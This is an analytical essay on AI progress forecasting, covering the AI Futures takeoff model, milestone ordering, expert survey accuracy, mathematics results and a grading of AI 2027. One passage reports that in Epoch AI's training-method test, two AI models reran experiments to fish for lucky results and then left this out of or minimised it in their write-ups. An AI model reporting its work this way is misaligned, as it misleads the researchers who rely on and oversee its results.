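The exponent $\rho$ is about −0.155, and because it is negative, a shortage of either input holds back the total. If both inputs start at 1, Lifland's estimate that unlimited coding speed would multiply experiment output by 15 implies that $\alpha$ is about 0.66. Coding ten times as fast then doubles the output of experiments, and coding a hundred times as fast multiplies it by only 3.5. The estimate of 15 is a guess, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

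Research taste, $T$, enters as a multiplier. Five times the taste gets five times the value out of the same experiments, and software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. The second stage is the period in which $T$ climbs from whatever level the AC has to that of the best human researcher. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first. Assuming AI fills the places of the people it replaces, an AI with median taste raises the average by only 12%. An AI with a taste of 3.7 multiplies it by about 3.4.

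In the third stage, better software gives AI better taste, which improves the software further. AI taste grows in proportion to $E^m$. If computing power and coding stay constant, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$, so progress accelerates when $m$ is larger than $\beta$. Otherwise it slows down unless the company adds chips. Each doubling of taste takes $2^{\beta/m-1}$ times as long as the one before. With the AI Futures Project's December medians, 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, that is about 20% longer each time. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings get quicker. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model has since August 2026 also simulated the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast accelerations less likely.

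Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models only this last stage. It holds compute for experiments constant and makes research labor proportional to the level of software. The simulation starts after AI has automated AI research, including both coding and taste, so the order in which they were automated doesn't affect its results.

### Whether the model allows taste to come first

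The AIFM can produce strong research taste before full coding automation, but only in a limited way. Effective compute drives every AI ability in the model.

| Quantity | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Effective compute |
| Efficiency of AI on those tasks | Effective compute |
| AI research taste | Effective compute |
| Arrival of TED-AI | How far AI research taste exceeds the SAR level |
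| Human staff | A projection over time |
| Chips | A projection over time |

The user sets how much taste an AC has when it arrives. The AI Futures Project lists this setting among the main influences on the second stage, which goes faster if AI is better at taste relative to coding. If the user sets it above the level of the best human researcher, AI passes that level before AC arrives, and research speeds up as soon as AI has better taste than even one member of the staff. SAR still cannot arrive before AC, so the two milestones arrive together.

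Within a single simulation, however, the settings chosen at the start determine the order. The simulation cannot produce a training method that improves only taste or a defect that holds back only coding. The order can differ between simulations because each one draws different settings, but the forecasters also made the rates of improvement in coding and taste correlated. With Kokotajlo's own settings from December 2025, taste followed coding. AC came in 2029, and AI matched the median company researcher in May 2030, by which time it had multiplied coding speed by about ten.

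The model constrains the order even more for its endpoint, TED-AI. The definition of TED-AI doesn't require it to come after SAR, but the user sets how many steps above SAR it lies, where each step is the distance from a median researcher to a top one. As long as that number is positive, the model rules out the order Erdil and Barnett thought likely, in which AI automates the rest of the economy's office work before it automates AI research. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion from research skill to general skill "very rough".

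Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simplified model, did not include a separate variable for research taste. Kwa thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and leaves later taste out of the model. If Kwa is right about early taste, asking whether coding or taste came first makes little sense until AI is good at both.

### Placing the AC milestone

To use the AC milestone in a simulation, forecasters have to decide how much effective compute it takes.

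In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. One of the modelers described the procedure in the discussion under it. They simulated progress by people alone to convert the release dates of past models into effective compute, and plotted time horizons against it. They then extended the trend to the horizon they thought an automated coder would need and read off the effective compute. They fitted the S-shaped coding curve to reach 100% at that level of compute and to match their estimate of current uplift.

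The forecasters used their own judgment to set the necessary horizon. Kokotajlo chose 3 years and Lifland about 125, more than five doublings apart. In the same discussion, a reader objected that nobody knows what a three-year horizon means, because the AI might handle a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with much less. The reader also thought both figures were far more than AI would need to automate enough coding for experiments and taste to become the bottleneck. One of the forecasters agreed about the 125 years. The second objection is a serious one for an endpoint forecast, because most of the speed-up from coding could arrive long before the milestone.

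Another reader questioned the use of a time-horizon trend that bends upward. The forecasters had argued that horizons must eventually shoot up, since AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length. The reader replied that this describes how the measurement behaves as AI improves and is no reason to expect AI that can replace engineers any sooner. The forecasters answered that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence of an AC. That holds if AI with a very long measured horizon can in fact replace engineers, which nobody had been able to test.

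In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% time horizon from three years to one, a change Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to the "impressiveness" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new estimate of four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The rest of that shift came from new measurements and a faster trend, as the previous estimate was 5.5 months per doubling. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update mentions no change in Lifland's required horizon.

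Opus 4.6's measured horizon supported a steeper trend in Kokotajlo's forecast, and its usefulness lowered the level that the trend had to reach. Both changes are justified if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested. But if it was impressive mainly because its horizon was long, the forecast counted some of the same evidence twice.

Moving a rung earlier can bring the endpoint closer even when AI has not changed. In the work-years example, if the coder arrives after one work-year instead of two and still doubles the speed of research, the endpoint moves from year 4 to year 3.5. This change is justified if the forecaster has learned that a less capable AI can double the speed of research. But if the forecaster has only applied the name "coder" to a weaker AI, the change is a mistake, because that AI would speed up research by less. Kokotajlo kept the definition of AC and changed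 only the time horizon thought to correspond to it, so the revision does not make this mistake.

In the AIFM, lowering the requirement affects progress both before and after the milestone. The coding curve rises from the same current uplift to 100% over a shorter range, so AI automates more of the coding at every level in between. The taste curve starts from the level of the AC, so it moves earlier too. After the April revision, the medians for both AC and TED-AI came forward by about a year and a half.

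The date of AC also affects how long superintelligence takes to follow. A reader in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that changing the shape of the time-horizon trend lengthened the time from AC to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over 4, even though the shape should matter only before AC. One of the forecasters then delayed AC in several different ways. When AC arrived in January 2040, superintelligence followed 4 years and 2 months later, and a different setting that put AC in December 2039 gave the same interval. This is probably because growth in computing power has slowed by then, although a higher requirement also makes the coding curve less steep.

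In August 2026, the forecasters added two other ways to place AC, as Lifland and colleagues describe. The one they prefer uses coding uplift. In its simplest form, it assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra productivity from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its value at AC at 20 and the doubling time of the extra productivity at 5 months, which gives

$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21\ \text{months}$$

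and puts AC in May 2028. The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. Anthropic's staff surveys had uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. Allowing for an unusually capable model at the end of that period made it 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 in deference to other researchers.

An error in the uplift threshold shifts the forecast date less than an error in a time-horizon threshold. The full AIFM implies an uplift of 32 at AC, and using 32 instead of 20 would delay the date by less than four months. The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's original time-horizon requirements would take about two years to cover, even if time horizons doubled every four months.

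In the full model, forecasters enter today's uplift and its growth rate, fit the coding curve to both, and find where the curve reaches 100%. This gives the effective compute needed for AC, so they don't have to guess it in advance. For the revenue method, they fit an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to a general index of AI capability, but they still have to guess what revenue such a company would have on reaching AC. Each forecaster takes a weighted mixture of the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. The methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, though the same people chose the inputs for all three.

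### Taste first, coding first, or neither

Adding research taste to the earlier example of six work-years shows how a change of order affects the endpoint. In this version, full coding automation doubles the speed of research, AI with the taste of a top researcher triples it, and the two together multiply it by six, as they would in the AIFM. The forecast is that coding arrives after two work-years and taste after four.

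| What happens | Calculation | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Coding after 2 work-years, taste after 4 (the forecast) | 2 + 2/2 + 2/6 | Year 3.3 |
| Taste after 2 work-years, coding after 4 | 2 + 2/3 + 2/6 | Year 3.0 |
| Coding after 1 work-year, taste only at the end | 1 + 5/2 | Year 3.5 |
| Neither until the end, but AI speeds up research by 1.2 through coding and by 1.5 through taste from the start | 6/(1.2 × 1.5) | Year 3.3 |

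**If taste arrives early,** the endpoint comes four months sooner, because the larger speed-up begins while human engineers are still writing the code and so applies for longer. The company's gain depends on how good the early taste is. By the AIFM's calculations, AI with the taste of a median researcher barely changes the pace, and most of the benefit comes once AI surpasses nearly everyone on the staff.

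Coding can still delay the endpoint if the endpoint includes it. Suppose full coding automation takes until year 5 because it depends on something that faster research can't speed up, such as years of experience with real companies' software. The endpoint then arrives in year 5 at the earliest, no matter how good the AI's taste has been since year 2.

**Coding arrives early but taste lags.** The coder arrives a year ahead of the forecast, but the endpoint comes two months late. A forecaster who saw the early coder and moved every later date a year earlier would expect the endpoint in year 2.3 and be wrong by 14 months. The early coder still helps, since the same lag in taste would otherwise have put the endpoint in year 4. But the forecast included a threefold speed-up from taste for the last two work-years, and a twofold speed-up from coding over a longer period doesn't quite replace it.

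Whether taste could lag that far behind depends on how AI acquires it. In the AIFM, faster coding improves taste only by raising effective compute. A commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste is a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. Researchers acquire it by running experiments or studying other people's, and it becomes less useful as the field moves into unfamiliar areas. If AI acquires taste in the same way, faster coding should improve it by making more experiments possible, though the limit would again be the compute available to run them.

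**Neither threshold is crossed, but both abilities help.** Two modest speed-ups from the start give the same date as the original forecast, which has two large speed-ups later. This case is plausible. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, although the SAR milestone had not yet been reached. In the example, a forecaster who recorded only completed milestones would have recorded none by the end of year 3, when researchers had already finished 5.4 of the six work-years.

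## How the predicted order has compared with what happened

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, has led a series of surveys asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks. The first ran in 2016, and later rounds repeated most of its questions. The 2023 round, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 2,778 respondents. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group in 2019 and re-analyzed the 2016 answers for comparison in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

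The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates come from the 2016 survey, except the one for the famous open problem, which comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers cited in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Task | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | AI had not done so by January 2022 |
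| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | The date passed without it |
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari video games | Late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2058 | Still ahead in December 2026 |
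| Prove theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish | About 2060 | By 2026 |
| Replace AI researchers | Later than research mathematics | Still ahead in December 2026 |

AI reached the Atari milestone 13 years earlier than predicted and the research mathematics milestone more than 30 years earlier, but it did not reach the Angry Birds and laundry milestones by the predicted dates. Both of the late tasks depend on predicting how objects move when something pushes them. This fits Moravec's paradox, though two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

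Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $d$ is the difference between a task's two ranks and $n$ is the number of tasks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The 2016 forecasts put Angry Birds first, followed by poker, Atari and publishable theorems. If AI beat the best Angry Birds players after January 2022 but before it could prove publishable theorems, the tasks arrived third, first, second and fourth. The squared differences between predicted and actual ranks are then 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. If Angry Birds came last, the squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the correlation is −0.2. Four tasks are too few to judge the forecasters by, because the timing of one video game result determines whether their order was better or worse than chance.

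Adding tasks can raise the correlation without making the test fairer. The correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.7 with the addition of a fifth task, replacing AI researchers, which was forecast to come last and hasn't happened yet. But it took little skill to predict that AI would master poker before it replaced AI researchers. A list that mixes near and distant tasks will show a high correlation even if its author has no idea how to order the near ones, which are the ones people use to update their forecasts.

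The respondents did better at predicting how many milestones would arrive than which ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four arrivals by January 2022, with a 95% interval from one to seven. Two had arrived, poker and Atari, and the difference between the forecast and actual numbers was not statistically significant. But respondents had predicted that one of those two would arrive in 2033.

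### Milestone dates and endpoint dates

Under a chained forecast, someone who expects early milestones should also expect an early endpoint. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between when respondents expected human-level AI and when they expected the milestones (p = 0.695 and 0.785). A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if no real one exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

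This suggests that experts in 2019 didn't form their forecasts by adding up gaps, or at least not gaps that started from these milestones. The evidence is weaker than the p-values make it look, because Zhang and colleagues asked each person about only three milestones and could easily have missed a modest correlation. It also doesn't show whether the milestones lead to human-level AI. Beating people at Angry Birds may have no bearing on that, in which case the respondents were right to keep the two dates separate.

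For 13 of 18 milestones, respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than respondents in 2016 had. The predicted date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for success in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. This happened even though a milestone had to be achieved and made public to count in 2019, whereas in 2016 it only had to be feasible for a leading lab. But the date for human-level AI barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be due to chance.

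Survey dates for the endpoint also depend heavily on its wording. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Grace's team asked about feasibility in both cases, so employers' slowness to adopt AI can't explain the 69-year gap. A machine that was better at every task should be able to do any occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

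The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with 45 years for all tasks and about 120 for all jobs, so the gap wasn't limited to one sample. Anyone who used these answers to build a sequence of milestones would place two nearly identical ones seven decades apart.

### Mathematics came early

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, about 28 years later.

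Other forecasters were closer but still late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who took part in that panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer from 17 forecasters to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035.

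These questions have different thresholds. The expert panel counted substantial help from AI, while the Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the solution as the work of mathematicians and AI models together, which meets the panel's threshold but probably not the Metaculus one. The Metaculus question could therefore stay open even after AI has solved a Millennium problem in every sense that matters to mathematics.

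AI systems had started to solve research-level mathematics problems a few months before. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to the ten problems in the First Proof test. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems gave an answer that received a passing grade.

Todd attributes the bad forecast partly to a gap that was much shorter than expected. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and then to need considerably more progress before it had genuinely new ideas. AI scored 94% by September 2026, the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution. Treated as a chained forecast, Todd's prediction had the two steps in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated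 the gap between them.

There is a good case that mathematics was a true inversion of the order the surveys predicted. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to do every task better than people by 2047, and researchers surveyed a year later expected it to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. AI solved the problem first. Both milestones were set before the event, and the result doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold is drawn, since AI in late 2026 is clearly not better than people at everything. The main weakness is that the two predicted dates are only seven years apart and come from different surveys. Outperforming people at every task also doesn't strictly require solving a problem that no person has solved, so the milestones could arrive in either order. Still, a forecaster who had treated the solution of a Millennium problem as a sign that AGI had already arrived would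 have drawn the wrong conclusion in September 2026.

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to do research mathematics before it replaced AI researchers. That order has held, though AI began doing research mathematics decades earlier than they predicted.

Forecasts of software ability were also too slow, but by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked for the longest 80% time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3 hours among the public, and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. According to Todd, AI reached the three-hour mark in April, when the survey had just opened. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the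 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The milestones did not all arrive early by the same proportion, so their predicted order did not necessarily hold. AI reached the forecast time horizons for software tasks months early and famous mathematical results decades early. Todd notes that large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared, which is what most forecasters had expected.

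One likely reason is that computers can check the answers. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. It works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. How hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how easily its answer can be checked. For example, a computer may need only minutes to verify a proof that took a century to find, but it may be a year before anyone knows whether a research direction was a good choice.

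Even within software, milestones defined by task length are less evenly spaced in difficulty than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI barely rises with the time people take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast with separate milestones for five-minute and twenty-minute tasks would have ranked tasks that are about equally hard for AI.

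### AI research is uneven

The milestones that matter most to forecasts like AI 2027 concern AI research itself, and the evidence on these from late 2026 is much harder to interpret. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

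In November, a second OpenAI report called *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for how often agents finish the tasks that researchers delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours, done without human help | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours, done without human help | 13% | 35% |

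OpenAI reached the intern rung by its own definition and on its own schedule, although the rung covers jobs lasting days and the company's agents finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour jobs alone. The phrase "under human direction" in the definition resolves most of this apparent conflict. In OpenAI's September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and those still count as successes for an intern. The definition also gives no success rate. OpenAI would not yet have reached a rung that required its agents to finish most half-day tasks unaided.

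The figures can also be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. METR assumes that the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of task length. Fitting such a curve through the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% point of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Two points can't test the shape of the curve, and the March value lies well outside both bands. But the two estimates imply a doubling every five months, not far from the four months usually quoted for METR's tasks. They are much shorter than the horizon on METR's tasks, which was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Delegated work is messier than a test, and researchers may step in when an agent would have managed alone. So two measures that are improving at about the same speed can reach the same milestone, such as completing four-hour tasks half the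 time, many months apart.

The differences between kinds of work are even larger. EconoTimes gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second kind of work as complex coding that agents fail 75% of the time.

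This is at most a weak inversion of the order in most ladders, which put coding below the rest of research. Watching a training run for signs of trouble is a research job, but it takes little of the judgment that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would need. Serving code is an especially demanding part of coding, and choosing the easiest coding tasks instead could restore the usual order. Nobody had listed these two tasks as rungs beforehand. Still, the figures show that "coding" is too broad to have a single arrival date.

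OpenAI's usage data are closer to the expected order. The company sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026, writing research and infrastructure code dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This fits the prediction that coding comes before research taste, but it could also mean that researchers preferred to keep those decisions.

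### Whether AI can invent a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of research ability, in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models trained before the SDPO paper was available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

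Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

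Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up altogether. This matters for the order of the rungs because a researcher who has to check every result saves much less time than the raw output suggests.

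The follow-up tests make it less clear that AI can code but lacks taste. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Even with the text of the paper, Fable 5 didn't score as well as the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and executing them both remain bottlenecks. Since AI fell short on both, the test can't settle which ability will come first.

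Compared with the Navier–Stokes solution, the result seems to reverse the predicted order. A ranking based on how long tasks take people would put a problem that had defeated mathematicians for decades far above a technique that one team could develop and publish. AI succeeded at the higher-ranked task first, and raising or lowering the threshold a little wouldn't change that.

But the two achievements also require different levels of reliability. A proof needs to work only once, and mathematicians can discard the failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success, but an assistant that succeeded 1% of the time would be useless. Epoch AI's task is in between, because a lab also needs only one good technique, but each attempt requires expensive experiments and a noisy result can look like a discovery. Part of the apparent inversion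 therefore comes from comparing AI's best result in mathematics with its typical result in research, and part is probably a real difference in how difficult the tasks are for AI.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Abilities that can be checked automatically were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. But when METR had AI design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

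Designing a useful evaluation is a fair example of research taste, so METR's result supports the usual predicted order, in which coding comes first. It is probably the best evidence for that order from late 2026, since the staff who judged the designs are the people who would have used them. But the result depends on a high threshold, "useful to METR", and zero successes could come from an AI that is far below it or just below it.

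| Comparison | Which came first | True inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Famous open problem and "every task" | The open problem | Probably, against the 2023 and 2024 surveys |
| Navier–Stokes problem and inventing a training method | The Navier–Stokes solution | Yes on a ladder of human effort, but the kinds of success differ |
| Monitoring training runs and writing serving code | Monitoring, at a 50% threshold | No, because both tasks are too narrow to stand for a rung |
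| "Research intern" and unaided half-day tasks | The intern | No, because an intern may have human help |
| Coding and research taste | Coding is ahead, and neither is complete | No |

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made numerical predictions for particular dates, which allows a different kind of check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gave each metric a pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, which Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 0.75 in July based on preliminary data.

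| Metric | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain |
| 80% coding time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 times the intended pace, or 0.66 times the pace of a faulty graph published with the scenario |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
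| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Growth from an early-2025 estimate | Behind, largely because the starting estimate was too high |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

Progress relative to the forecast varied widely even among metrics for the same thing. In coding, SWE-bench Verified scores rose much more slowly than forecast, while the time horizon kept up with the intended forecast. One company's valuation was $300 billion in April 2025 and was forecast to reach $500 billion in two months. It took six months, a third of the expected pace, while the company's revenue was ahead of the forecast.

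Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was similar to their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Progress on this metric looked slow mainly because they had since revised their estimate of the starting point, so the slow pace doesn't imply that future uplift will grow more slowly by the same proportion.

The average also depends on whether the predictions are grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the method, when they grouped the predictions into categories. They got a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84 when they counted each prediction separately. They preferred the categories, but there is no neutral way to decide how many coding benchmarks should count as much as one company's valuation.

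An average pace can hide large differences between the measures in it. AI 2027 has coding close to full automation at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario came out. At the average pace of 0.65, coding would reach that point after 32 months, at the end of 2027. At the time horizon's pace of 1.04, it would take 20 months, until December 2026, and at the valuation's pace of a third, it would take 63 months, until mid-2030. A stock valuation is clearly a worse guide to coding than a coding test, but both contribute to the average.

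Averaging the pace of progress across metrics can also hide a delay. Suppose two metrics are both expected to reach their targets after 24 months, but one moves at 1.5 times the expected pace and the other at half of it. Their average pace matches the forecast, but the first reaches its target after 16 months and the second after 48, an average of 32. If the endpoint needs both, it comes two years late.

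By autumn 2026, the order of some metrics had changed. Todd compares AI 2027's forecast of $38 billion in annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 with Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion. Uplift had been behind the scenario, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the roughly twofold speed-up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was several months ahead of it. Todd put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which made AI 2027 one of the more accurate forecasts despite its reputation for being aggressive.

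These grades test one small claim about order. AI 2027 predicted that specialized coding and research agents would start to change their professions while general personal assistants struggled to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both halves correct, and pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. They were grading their own forecast, and phrases like "starting to change" are loose enough to allow generous grading. But the revenue is hard to dispute, and this is at least one case in which coding came first, as AI 2027 predicted. The grades don't test the order in which the scenario expected a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher, because it placed both after 2025.

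## How far the remaining dates should move

When progress runs ahead of or behind schedule, a forecaster can shrink or stretch the remaining schedule in proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take longer still, because computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

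A single factor works only if the milestones are all early or all late. Suppose a forecast made in year 0 puts full coding automation in year 4, AI with a top scientist's research taste in year 6 and the endpoint in year 9. In year 4, AI has that research taste, but coding isn't fully automated. The early taste milestone implies that progress is 1.5 times as fast as forecast and the endpoint is due in year 6, while the late coding milestone implies that progress is slower than forecast and the endpoint is due after year 9.

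A better approach is to ask what the missing rung was for, then how much to keep trusting the order, and then when the missing rung is now likely to arrive. This approach applies textbook probability to capability ladders and doesn't come from any published AI forecast. The figures in the example are invented, and the example leaves out any speed-up that AI gives to research so that only the order matters.

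### What the missing rung was for

The forecast allowed three years between taste and the endpoint. Whether those three years can start in year 4 depends on the role of coding.

| Role of coding | How to date the endpoint | If coding arrives in year 5 | If coding arrives in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | Taste + 3 years | Year 7 | Year 7 |
| Alternative to taste | Earlier of the two + 3 years | Year 7 | Year 7 |
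| Component of the endpoint | Taste + 3 years, or coding if later | Year 7 | Year 8 |
| Prerequisite for the last three years of work | Later of the two + 3 years | Year 8 | Year 11 |

If coding was only an indicator, the forecaster can drop it, along with the two years between coding and taste. The same date follows if the last stretch can begin with either ability without the other. *A picture guide to cancer progression and monotonic accumulation models* (2023) describes a similar distinction for tumors, between models in which a mutation requires all of its predecessors and models in which it requires only one. Data-efficient learning may be an AI example, since learning from a whole fleet of deployed agents might substitute for it.

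However, removing a milestone from the forecast can lengthen the gap after it. Jurkovic's gap for working without ready-made tests, for example, was short partly because AI would already have made much of the necessary progress by reaching earlier milestones. If AI bypassed those milestones, a longer gap later would offset some of the time saved.

If coding is a component of the endpoint, it still has to arrive. An endpoint with many components waits for the slowest, which can take far longer than the typical one. Gerstung and Beerenwinkel (2008), in *Waiting time models of cancer progression*, give a formula for how long it takes to accumulate any $k$ of $d$ independent mutations. If each has the same constant chance of occurring per unit of time, and takes one year on average, the expected wait in years is

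$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{d-j+1}$$

The formula, applied to 100 abilities instead of mutations, gives a wait of 5.2 years for all of them and 2.9 years for the first 95. The last five account for 44% of the wait. AI could therefore pass a test like the one for TED-AI, which requires it to automate 95% of remote jobs, much earlier than a test that requires it to automate every job. An early arrival among the first 95 abilities would barely affect either date.

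If taste arrives before full coding ability, then full coding ability was not a prerequisite for taste. Coding might still be a prerequisite for the last stretch, as in the bottom row of the table. In that case, if coding took until year 6, the endpoint would still come in year 9 despite the early arrival of taste.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that METR's report on faster AI research at Anthropic gives people with long timelines no reason to change their minds about the step from SAR to TED-AI. These people often think the step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields, and the report covers only the automation of AI research. Tadepalli is right about the length of the step. But if SAR arrives two years early and the step stays the same length, TED-AI also arrives two years early, unless the missing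 data would have held it up anyway.

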